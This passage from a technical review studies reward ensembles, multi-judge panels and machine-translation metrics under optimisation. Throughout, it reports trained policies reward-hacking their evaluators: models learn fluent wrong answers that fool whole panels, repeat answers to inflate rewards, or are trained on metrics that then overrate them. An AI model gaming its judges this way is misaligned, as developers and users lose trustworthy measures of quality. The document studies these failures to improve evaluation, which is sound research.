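The last rule lowers the reward when the proxies disagree, and λ sets how strongly.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score never fell when the proxy scores were combined by taking their minimum or penalised mean. Ensembles finished about 30% above single proxies with clean labels and about 75% above them with noisy ones. The plain mean also helped, but with noisy labels its gold score peaked and then declined. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it with almost no loss of performance, whereas a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited its performance.

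These are the best results for ensembles under optimisation, but the experimental design favoured ensembles. All five proxies were trained to imitate the same gold model that later evaluated them, so they were less likely to all share a mistake.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models from separate pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The first kind did better, and both beat single reward models. Some gaming persisted in both kinds because all the members made similar errors. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar gold scores for three separate reward models and for one model with three output layers. Separately fine-tuned copies of similar models may therefore add little beyond what a few extra output layers provide.

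### What averaging removes

A judge's error on an output has a part that all the judges share, c, and a part of its own, u. For judge number j,

score of judge j = quality + c + uⱼ.

Suppose an answer has quality 0.60 and every judge overrates it by 0.15 because of its confident tone. Three judges also make individual errors of +0.09, −0.06 and −0.03, so they score it 0.84, 0.69 and 0.72. The average is 0.75, because averaging cancels the individual errors but leaves all of the shared 0.15.

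Separate errors rarely cancel so exactly, but they shrink as the panel grows. If they are independent of one another and of c, the average of k judges has

error variance = Var(c) + Var(u) ÷ k.

Let σ² be the error variance of a single judge and ρ the correlation between two judges' errors, which in this model is Var(c) ÷ σ². The panel's error variance is then σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k. Since n independent judges would have an error variance of σ² ÷ n, the panel is worth

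effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

### How many votes a panel is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this overlap for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four tests used language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two answers.

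On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 effective votes.

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. The last column of the table gives the accuracy Kohli predicts for a majority vote if the judges erred independently at each level of difficulty.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
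|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single judge understates the panel's value a little, because a developer needs a set of correct answers to find out which judge is best. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so a developer who would otherwise pick one at random would gain 4.5 points on average by using the panel's vote. A panel therefore protects against picking a bad judge, though it can do worse than a good one. This also makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Verga and colleagues.

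Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the overlap in their errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their estimated reliability, but no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

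An imperfect answer key could exaggerate these correlations. When the key is wrong, all the judges that answer correctly are marked wrong together. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the equivalent for numerical scores, where independent noise in the reference measure adds its full variance to the judges' apparent shared error. Kohli's labels could have this problem on items where the 100 people were nearly evenly split. But it can't be the main explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80 people agreed, and it was worth the least on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't come from human votes.

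Adding many more judges does not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 models on the same three inference tasks and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split between three labels. By that measure, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels on the three tasks. Extrapolating to an unlimited panel of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

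Choosing judges that differ from one another improved the panel slightly. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges, replaced at most two, and raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The strongest judges had largely duplicated one another. However, finding these swaps requires labelled data.

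### A unanimous panel under training

Training can produce more of the errors that judges share than a fixed dataset contains. The strictest safeguard is to accept an output only if every judge accepts it. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies this rule for database queries and describes it as suited to deployments that put safety first. Zhou tested it on the maths answers from the self-training experiments, in which Qwen3-4B learned from its own verdicts. Judges from two other model families that played no part in the training also assessed the answers. The table shows the run in which the panel's false-positive rate rose least.

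| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

Averaged over three runs, the unanimous panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% to 65%. The panel initially accepted correct answers 32 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but by the end this gap had fallen to 8 points, so its verdict carried little information about correctness.

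After training in the run shown, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer about 48% of the time (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92). They jointly accepted 55%, barely less than the 57% that the Llama judge accepted alone, so the other two judges added almost no protection.

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict of the three-judge panel as the training reward. On a set of 128 test questions, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a larger judge with no role in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that also passed a fourth judge, rather than a separate trick for each judge on the panel.

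Requiring unanimity helped more on outputs that had not been optimised. Three judges assessed programs that a small model wrote before any training, and individually accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong ones. All three accepted 16% of the wrong programs, well below the strictest judge's 26% but more than twice the 7% expected if their errors were independent.

### The argument against every monotone voting rule

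Zhou also offers a proof that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem. It covers every monotone rule, meaning one in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting, unanimity and a threshold on the average vote are all monotone. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All the judges respond to one common signal, the plausibility of a wrong answer, and none becomes less likely to accept as plausibility rises.
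- Once plausibility is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent.
- The rule accepts an output that every judge accepts.

Under these assumptions, making wrong answers more plausible can never lower the panel's false-positive rate. If every judge's chance of accepting them approaches 100%, the panel's does too.

Suppose three judges each accept 10% of implausible wrong answers and 90% of plausible ones, and half the wrong answers are plausible. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Independent judges would unanimously accept 12.5% of them (0.5³), but these three accept 36.5%, the average of 0.1³ and 0.9³. If training makes all the wrong answers plausible, unanimous acceptance doubles to 73% and majority acceptance rises from 50% to 97%. Both rules become less reliable, though unanimity is still the better one.

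The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. A judge that rejected 90% of wrong answers, however plausible they looked, would hold a unanimous panel's false-positive rate to at most 10%, and nothing in the proof rules out such a judge. The theorem therefore shows only that no monotone rule can repair a panel whose members all come to accept the same outputs, not that every panel must fail. Zhou's measurements fit the first assumption only loosely. Acceptances of wrong answers by any two of the three judges had correlations between 0.29 and 0.38, which leaves much disagreement that one common signal does not obviously explain. The independence assumption favours a unanimous panel, because any further overlap in the judges' errors would let more wrong answers through.

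### Four evaluators and a late collapse

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which initially solved about 30% of GSM8K problems and so, unlike Zhou's policy, had much room to improve. They asked an evaluator whether each answer was correct and used the log probability it gave to "yes" as the reward. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%, close to the result of training with the correct answers.

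When they continued training far beyond that point, the reward kept rising and accuracy fell sharply. The policy repeated its final answer many times or wrote empty claims that its conclusion was the only logical one. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Mistral Nemo. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the combined reward kept rising. The policy was again producing formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

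Averaging logarithms penalises a single low score more than ordinary averaging does. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. One very low score should therefore have reduced the policy's reward considerably, which suggests that few such scores remained by the end of training. The paper plots the collapse but gives no figures for its size, and all four evaluators were small base models. It does establish that a panel can be a useful reward for part of a run and a harmful one later.

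### How much search a panel can withstand

Afrin and Shihab connect the algebra of shared error to the amount of optimisation. They consider best-of-n selection by a panel's average score, where the panel's error on each candidate has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Apart from any error that is the same for every answer to a question, and so can't affect the choice, the winner's score overstates its quality on average by at most

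√(2 × v × log n).

The expected loss in quality, compared with picking the best candidate, is at most twice this amount.

Under this formula, halving v allows log n to double, and so n to grow to its square, before the limit returns to its old value. Four judges with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 votes. If one of them reaches a certain limit at 32 candidates, the four together reach it at 32 to the power 1.6, or 256. An unlimited number of such judges would reach it at 1,024, while four judges with a correlation of 0.2, worth 2.5 votes, would reach it at about 5,800. Reducing the correlation therefore allows far more search than adding judges does, but if the judges share any error, the limit eventually rises past any given level as n grows.

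This is an upper limit that holds under stated conditions, not a prediction. Wahi's example of a rare output that the judge hugely overrates shows how the conditions can fail. If a whole panel overrates such an output, the variance measured on ordinary answers will barely reflect it, so a limit calculated from that variance would be far too optimistic. The guarantee can extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors on new candidates stay within the same limits. Afrin and Shihab say it does not cover training in which this condition can fail, and in Zhou's experiments, training changed the errors.

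In their 2026 test on real reward models, a panel did reduce overstatement. A very small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and each of the 31 panels that can be formed from five reward models picked the solution it judged best. The full panel's choices were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model's (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated the quality of those choices clearly less. Both effects came from selecting among existing answers, not from training. The full panel chose a correct solution for only 12 problems, although 44 had at least one correct solution among the 32.

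An earlier test by the same authors also compared four judges with one, using two small generators and a separate reward model to measure quality. The four judges were worth about 1.5 independent votes. At 32 candidates, they cut the overstatement by a third with one generator and by nearly half with the other, but reduced the loss in quality by only 10% and 16%, respectively. A more accurate score is useful for evaluation, but the user may not receive a much better answer.

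### Comparing the rules

In an invented example that illustrates each rule, three judges score three answers between 0 and 1. The vote accepts scores of at least 0.5, and the penalised mean uses λ = 1.

| Answer | True quality | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Majority | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools nobody | 0.65 | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | accept | 0.65 |
| Fools two judges | 0.30 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | accept | 0.62 |
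| Fools all three | 0.30 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | accept | 0.90 |

The mean ranks the answer that fools two judges above the honest one. The minimum and the penalised mean rank the honest answer higher, and the majority vote doesn't distinguish between the two. Every rule fails against the answer that fools all three judges. Zhou's proof doesn't cover the penalised mean, which is not monotone because a higher score from one judge can increase the variance and lower the total. The penalised mean still fails in this case because there is no variance to penalise when all the judges agree.

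Strict rules can also penalise good answers. The minimum is the harshest judge's score, even when that judge is wrong. Several judges can wrongly reject the same answer, as in Yue and Vance's experiment, where a strict vote of five judges rejected most of the correct answers about former states.

The measured differences between rules depend on the setting. Coste and colleagues found that the minimum and the penalised mean clearly outperformed the plain mean when the preference labels were noisy. In Afrin and Shihab's test, the minimum, the penalised mean and a rule that weighted judges by their error correlations each found 13 correct solutions, against 12 for the plain mean and 9 for the single reward model that had looked best beforehand. None of these rules differed reliably from the mean, but with so few correct solutions the test could have detected only a large difference. Zhou's and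 Kohli's results on unanimous and majority votes suggest that the choice of rule may not help much when the judges' errors overlap heavily.

Disagreement among judges is also an unreliable sign that their average score is wrong. In the model above, the expected variance among k judges' scores is Var(u) × (k − 1) ÷ k, which does not depend on the shared error c. Judges can therefore disagree a lot about outputs whose average score is accurate, and agree closely about outputs they all overrate. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can find the shared error. If quality were 0.1 lower on some answers and the shared error 0.1 higher, every judge would give the same scores, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality to tell the two cases apart.

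### When a panel helps

The experiments where combining judges worked and those where it failed differ in why the judges made mistakes. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the five proxies imitated one gold model and differed by random seed, and optimisation mostly exploited mistakes that at least one of them did not make. In the experiments by Zhou and by Rentschler and Roberts, every judge had to assess a solution without the correct answer, so a convincing wrong solution could mislead them all. Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this difference matters, because they varied how the reward models differed and found that more diverse ensembles performed better. The other studies also differ in model size, task and training method, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

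The amount of optimisation also matters. Rentschler and Roberts's panel was a good reward early in training and a bad one later, though its evaluators and rule stayed the same. Best-of-n with a few dozen candidates optimises against a panel much less than hundreds of training steps do.

Before relying on a panel, a developer can take a sample of outputs known to be wrong and count how many the whole panel accepts. If that share is close to the strictest judge's false-positive rate, the other judges use more compute but add little protection. Zhou's panel was already close to this point before training, when it accepted 44% of wrong outputs and the Llama judge alone accepted 48%. As with a single judge, the developer has to repeat the count as training proceeds. A judge that is weaker overall can still be worth including if it rejects wrong outputs that the others accept.

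## Combining metrics in machine translation

The experiments that optimised against panels of judges checked the results with answer keys or other models, not human raters. Machine translation offers more direct evidence because developers routinely use automatic metrics to improve their systems and then have people rate the translations. At the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), teams submit translations of the same new texts, and paid annotators, many of them professional translators, rate a large share of the entries. Some entries come from systems trained or tuned on automatic metrics, so comparing the metric rankings with the human ranking shows how far the metrics overrate those systems.

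### Three kinds of metric

Word-overlap metrics include BLEU, described earlier, and chrF, which counts shared character sequences instead of whole words. Learned metrics such as COMET, MetricX and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings. Most of them need a reference, but quality-estimation (QE) versions such as CometKiwi use only the source text and the translation. A general language model can also judge translations, and WMT uses a prompt called GEMBA-ESA for this.

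Learned metrics resemble the reward models in the 2022 overoptimisation experiments more than they resemble prompted judges. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data, which is a separate reason for them to make the same mistakes. (This paper predates the tests of self-preference on failed outputs, which some of the same researchers ran.) Kohli's nine judges also shared many of their mistakes, so LLM judges have the same basic problem, but effects measured with learned metrics may differ in size for judges. Evidence from word-overlap metrics is the least relevant to judges, because the typical mistake of these metrics is to reject an unusual wording.

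### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A reference-based metric can't directly choose between translations of a new text, because nobody has written a reference for it yet. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the system's other attempts as substitutes. The system samples n candidate translations, the metric scores each candidate against each of the others as if the other were the reference, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest average:

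score of candidate y = sum of metric(y, r) over the other candidates r ÷ (n − 1).

In an invented example, a sentence says that a parcel leaves on Tuesday, and the system samples three translations. A and B both say Thursday in slightly different words, and C correctly says Tuesday. The metric scores A and B at 0.9 against each other, A and C at 0.6, and B and C at 0.5.

| Candidate | Scores against the others | Average |
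|---|---|---|
| A ("Thursday") | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B ("Thursday") | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |
| C ("Tuesday") | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.55 |

The system returns A. The method normally works because good translations tend to resemble one another, while bad ones tend to contain different errors. Here two candidates contain the same mistake, and the calculation does not use the source sentence.

A QE metric can score each candidate on its own, so selecting with one is ordinary best-of-n.

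### Selecting with one metric or several

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested both procedures on 14 language pairs. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced 128 candidate translations for each segment. The researchers selected among these with one metric at a time, then scored the selections with all the metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and uses no metric. The table gives averages over the language pairs. For MetricX, lower scores are better.

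| Selected with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 49.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

On each metric, the translations selected with that metric scored best. Scores on related metrics also improved. Selecting with MetricX-QE improved the MetricX score by 43% and also improved the score on XCOMET-XXL, a learned metric from another family, but chrF fell by almost eight points. COMET22 also fell slightly, so not every learned metric overrated these translations.

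The automatic scores alone don't show which metrics were right, so Kovacs and colleagues also used human raters. They took 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. Raters marked the errors in every translation using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that converts them into a score from 0 (no errors) to 25. The same rater scored all 11 or 15 versions of a given segment, so a strict rater could not put one version at a disadvantage. But each version had only one rater, so we can't tell from the study how consistent the ratings were.

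Selecting translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX on Chinese–English and MetricX-QE on English–Malayalam, raters found the selected translations significantly worse than the greedy ones, although other learned metrics had scored them significantly better. A developer who selected with MetricX and checked with XCOMET would have reported an improvement that the raters did not find.

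An ensemble of metrics did better. For each segment, every metric in the ensemble ranked the 128 candidates, and the system kept the candidate with the best average rank. The most successful version combined learned and word-overlap metrics whose licences allow commercial use. It beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001) and was the best method in five of the six language pairs. It also beat the same ensemble without the word-overlap metrics. This suggests that including metrics with different kinds of errors helps, but the reported significance tests compare each method only with greedy decoding.

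One Chinese sentence shows how the ensemble can help. A seller, asked whether an order has shipped, says "not yet" and adds that it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and the rater gave it 10 error points for inaccuracy. CometKiwi and COMET22 scored that translation below the greedy one, and the ensemble avoided it. But the ensemble's choice had two points of fluency errors, compared with one for the greedy translation and none for the translation CometKiwi selected alone.

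Earlier studies had found that people preferred single-metric MBR to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that their results differ because translation models have changed. Older systems produced clumsy translations, so selecting with a metric that rewarded fluency could improve them. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them above the professional references in all six language pairs. Fluency had little room to improve, so the metrics' tolerance of inaccurate translations mattered more. This fits the model of quality, bias and noise, in which choosing among about equally good candidates mostly selects for bias. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the study tested only one translation model.

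### Metric interference

Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for cases where a system's output is evaluated with the same metric that influenced it, or a related one. They compared two ways this happens.

The first was filtering of training data. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three QE metrics. On English–Chinese, the model trained on each metric's selection scored highest on that metric. The filtered models also scored above the model trained on random examples on almost all the metrics, including the word-overlap ones, so filtering probably did help. But which of the three filters looked best depended on the evaluation metric.

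MBR decoding distorted the scores much more. Selecting with COMET among 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a model specialised for translation, raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Pombal and colleagues also compared the metrics on individual translations. Between a larger and a smaller Tower model, with no metric involved in selection, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. When the two systems differed in whether COMET was used for selection, the metrics agreed on about 63%, and in about a third of cases COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. Between ordinary systems, a gain of that size would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

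Selecting with BLEURT inflated the COMET scores too, though by less. A system that selected with COMET also had inflated COMET scores relative to human ratings from WMT's 2024 contest.

The same paper includes a small test with two language models built for judging, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese–English translation. Higher is better on all four measures.

| Selected with | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
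|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (greedy) | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.6 | 49.8 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.8 | 47.0 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.0 | 47.2 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.3 | 48.9 |

Each judge strongly favoured the translations selected with it and slightly favoured those selected with the other judge, while COMET and chrF scores fell. Learned metrics produced the same pattern, which is some reason to think that the findings carry over to language-model judges. However, both judges are small by current standards, and nobody rated these translations by hand, so the judges may have detected improvements that COMET and chrF missed.

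### Correcting the score afterwards

Developers who know that a metric has influenced a system usually evaluate it with a different metric. Pombal and colleagues tested this practice on the 2024 contest, where a larger Tower model had used COMET for MBR decoding. The Tower model came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in all of them in the human ratings.

They also tested a correction, MintAdjust, which is trained to predict COMET's score for a translation from the scores of other metrics, using translations from a system that COMET did not influence. Its predictions then replace COMET's real scores for the optimised system's translations. If COMET gives a translation 88, but its other scores are typical of translations that get 85, MintAdjust gives it about 85. The method needs no human ratings.

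To measure success, the researchers took every pair of systems that included the Tower model and calculated how confidently the human ratings, and then the metric, put one above the other:

agreement = average over pairs of [ 1 − | p from the humans − p from the metric | ],

where each p is the p-value of a test of whether the first system is better. Perfect agreement is 1. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest rivals.

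| Evaluated with | All pairs | Strongest rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| average of these four | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| COMET, which had selected the translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Neither switching to another learned metric nor averaging four metrics worked better than keeping the compromised one. chrF, the metric least like COMET, agreed with human judgments far less than the others did. MintAdjust improved on COMET by 0.0001 over all pairs and by 0.007 against the strongest rivals, so its measured benefit was close to zero. One variant, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations, reached 0.866. This is more promising, but it is the best result from many variants scored on the same test data, and using only reference-based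 metrics also raised the score of simple averaging to 0.834.

### The 2025 and 2026 contests

For the 2025 contest, WMT's organisers built a broader ensemble, partly to limit the effect of systems tuned on a particular metric. According to *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), the ensemble for most languages combined two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A), two reference-based learned metrics and one QE metric. For each metric, the organisers subtracted the median system's score from each system's score and divided by the distance from the 25th percentile to the top. They then averaged the five results with equal weights and rescaled them so that the best system got 1. They warned that the ranking might still favour metric-optimised systems, because learned metrics correlate strongly with one another and some teams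 had used the GEMBA-ESA prompt itself as a training reward.

At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. Its developers had trained it with GRPO, using rewards from a larger version of XCOMET and from a GEMBA prompt given to DeepSeek-V3. Both were close relatives of metrics in the ensemble used for the automatic ranking. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that this training may explain why human annotators placed the system lower. The annotators, who marked the errors in each segment and then scored it from 0 to 100, put the system statistically level with the best entry in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall in the human evaluation.

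| From English into | Shy: automatic rank | Shy: human score | Shy: human rank | Gemini: automatic rank | Gemini: human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 8–12 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 5 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 5–6 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 2 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 1–4 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 2–4 | 4.0 | 83.8 |

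These results show that the metrics overrated the system. They don't show that training on the metrics made it worse, because there is no version trained without the metric rewards to compare it with. It was still the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs. The human scores are also imperfect. On Japanese, where Shy-hunyuan-MT fell a long way, two annotators' scores for the same segments correlated at only 0.28.

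The individual scores for English–Czech suggest that the LLM judges were harder to game than the learned metrics. Both judges scored Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as the annotators did, although Command A's margin was only 0.1 points. All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT clearly higher, which put it ahead in the average too. XCOMET ranked Laniqo, an entry that had used MBR and QE selection, second overall. Both judges scored it well below the leaders, and annotators ranked it between 17th and 19th of the 20 entries they assessed. This evidence covers only one language pair, and the judges may have done better partly because fewer teams had optimised against them.

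In Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic metrics but got 3.2 out of 100 from the annotators. This is poor evidence of gaming, even though the gap looks the most extreme. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and a commercial translation service the organisers had added for comparison scored only 1.7. All five metrics did share an error, however. Even the two judges, whose prompt named the target language, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75.

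The organisers also used the ensemble to choose which entries people would assess. They took the eight best small open systems by automatic rank, then added the best of the remaining entries until the list had about 18. Entries that were not selected kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system with an inflated score could therefore displace a better one, which would then receive no human assessment.

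The organisers dropped preselection by automatic metrics from their plans for 2026, so people would assess every system (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The contest page keeps only an option to remove obviously bad outliers (WMT, 2026). To make this affordable, annotators will compare translations with one another, and weaker systems will get fewer and fewer ratings as the evaluation proceeds. In the accompanying task for evaluation metrics, any references will be machine translations that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). This creates a new risk, because if a metric does the selecting, its preferences could enter the reference that other metrics use.

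### Metrics for optimising and metrics for checking

A developer with several metrics can combine them in the optimisation target or keep one back to check the result. The evidence from the translation studies supports combining them for optimisation. In Kovacs and colleagues' experiment, only the ensemble produced translations that people clearly preferred to those from greedy decoding. Its advantage probably came more from avoiding individual metrics' bad choices than from being much more accurate overall. On human-rated Chinese–English translations, the average of three learned metrics had a rank correlation of 0.346 with human scores, compared with 0.335 for the best of the three alone. For English–German, the figures were 0.127 and 0.126.

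An ensemble takes more compute than a single metric, because MBR with 128 candidates requires about 16,000 comparisons per segment for each metric. Kovacs and colleagues reduced the compute by using QE metrics to select a shortlist and running MBR only on that.

Reserving a metric to check the results helped much less. A reserved learned metric shared too many biases with the metric used for selection, and chrF, which shared fewer, matched human judgements poorly. A larger ensemble also leaves fewer unrelated metrics for the check. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the metrics share, so a broad ensemble can't replace an independent check, as the 2025 ranking showed. For a developer who can afford some human ratings, the most useful comparison is between the optimised translations and the same model's greedy ones, with one rater scoring both versions of each segment.

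## Pairing a judge with a different kind of evidence

Several judges can accept the same fluent wrong answer, so developers can pair a judge with evidence that depends less on how an answer reads, such as an independent solution, a program's test or a human label.

### A judge that answers first

After Zhou's policy had trained on its own verdicts, it wrote wrong answers that most judges accepted. Zhou then tried two other prompts with the same Qwen3-4B judge on 128 questions. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own final answer before comparing. It could see the policy's answer in both cases. When Zhou hid that answer until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted a similar share of wrong answers on the full test set, about 1%, and 97% of correct ones.

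This works because the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If a wrong answer matches, the judge's answer must be wrong too, so

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The measured rate was lower because the judge has to make the same mistake as the policy, and most of its mistakes were different. The judge's own accuracy sets this ceiling only if the policy's answer doesn't influence the judge. Zhou takes the 71.9% under the recompute prompt as evidence of such influence.

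The bound uses the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong, which are usually the harder ones. Suppose a judge solves 93% of all questions and the policy fails on 10%. If all the judge's errors are on questions the policy also got wrong, the judge could accept up to 70% of the wrong answers. These accepted answers would still be at most 7% of all outputs, because the judge is wrong on only 7% of questions.

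Zhou also used the independent solution as the training reward. In checks during three runs, this reward accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed. The judge also had a large advantage over the policy, which solved only 21% of the problems with its reasoning suppressed. A developer with such a judge could simply use its answers as an answer key.

Asking a weak judge to write its own program before judging can make its judgements worse. In a test without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. Picking the program it preferred raised the true pass rate only from 27% to 29%, while the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true rate by 59 points. When the judge had to write its own program first, the gap grew to 64 points because most of the programs it wrote for this step were wrong. The same step helped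 the larger Qwen3-8B judge, whose gap fell from 38 points to 23.

The bound assumes that a program can tell whether two answers match, as it can with numbers, dates or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays, or two good pieces of medical or business advice, may have hardly a sentence in common. A judge that drafted its own essay first would still have to compare it with the submitted one by reading both. Zhou suggests that for such tasks the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests beforehand, but did not try this.

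### Checks that a program can run

Fixed rules, such as requiring code to pass a test, can cover part of what a judge would otherwise have to assess. An answer's confident tone doesn't affect whether its code passes, but an answer can meet a rule without being good.

| Check | What passing shows | How a bad output can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | It handles only those inputs |
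| Exact match | The final answer equals the key | The policy guessed or found the key |
| Citation check | The source exists and contains the quotation | The quotation doesn't support the claim |
| Format check | The required parts are present | The parts have no useful content |

Fixed rules can also fail good outputs. Wahi describes a rule for contract review that compared the passage an agent quoted with the one a human reviewer had marked. The shared words had to make up at least half of all the words appearing in either passage, so an agent that correctly quoted only the operative sentence of a long clause could fail.

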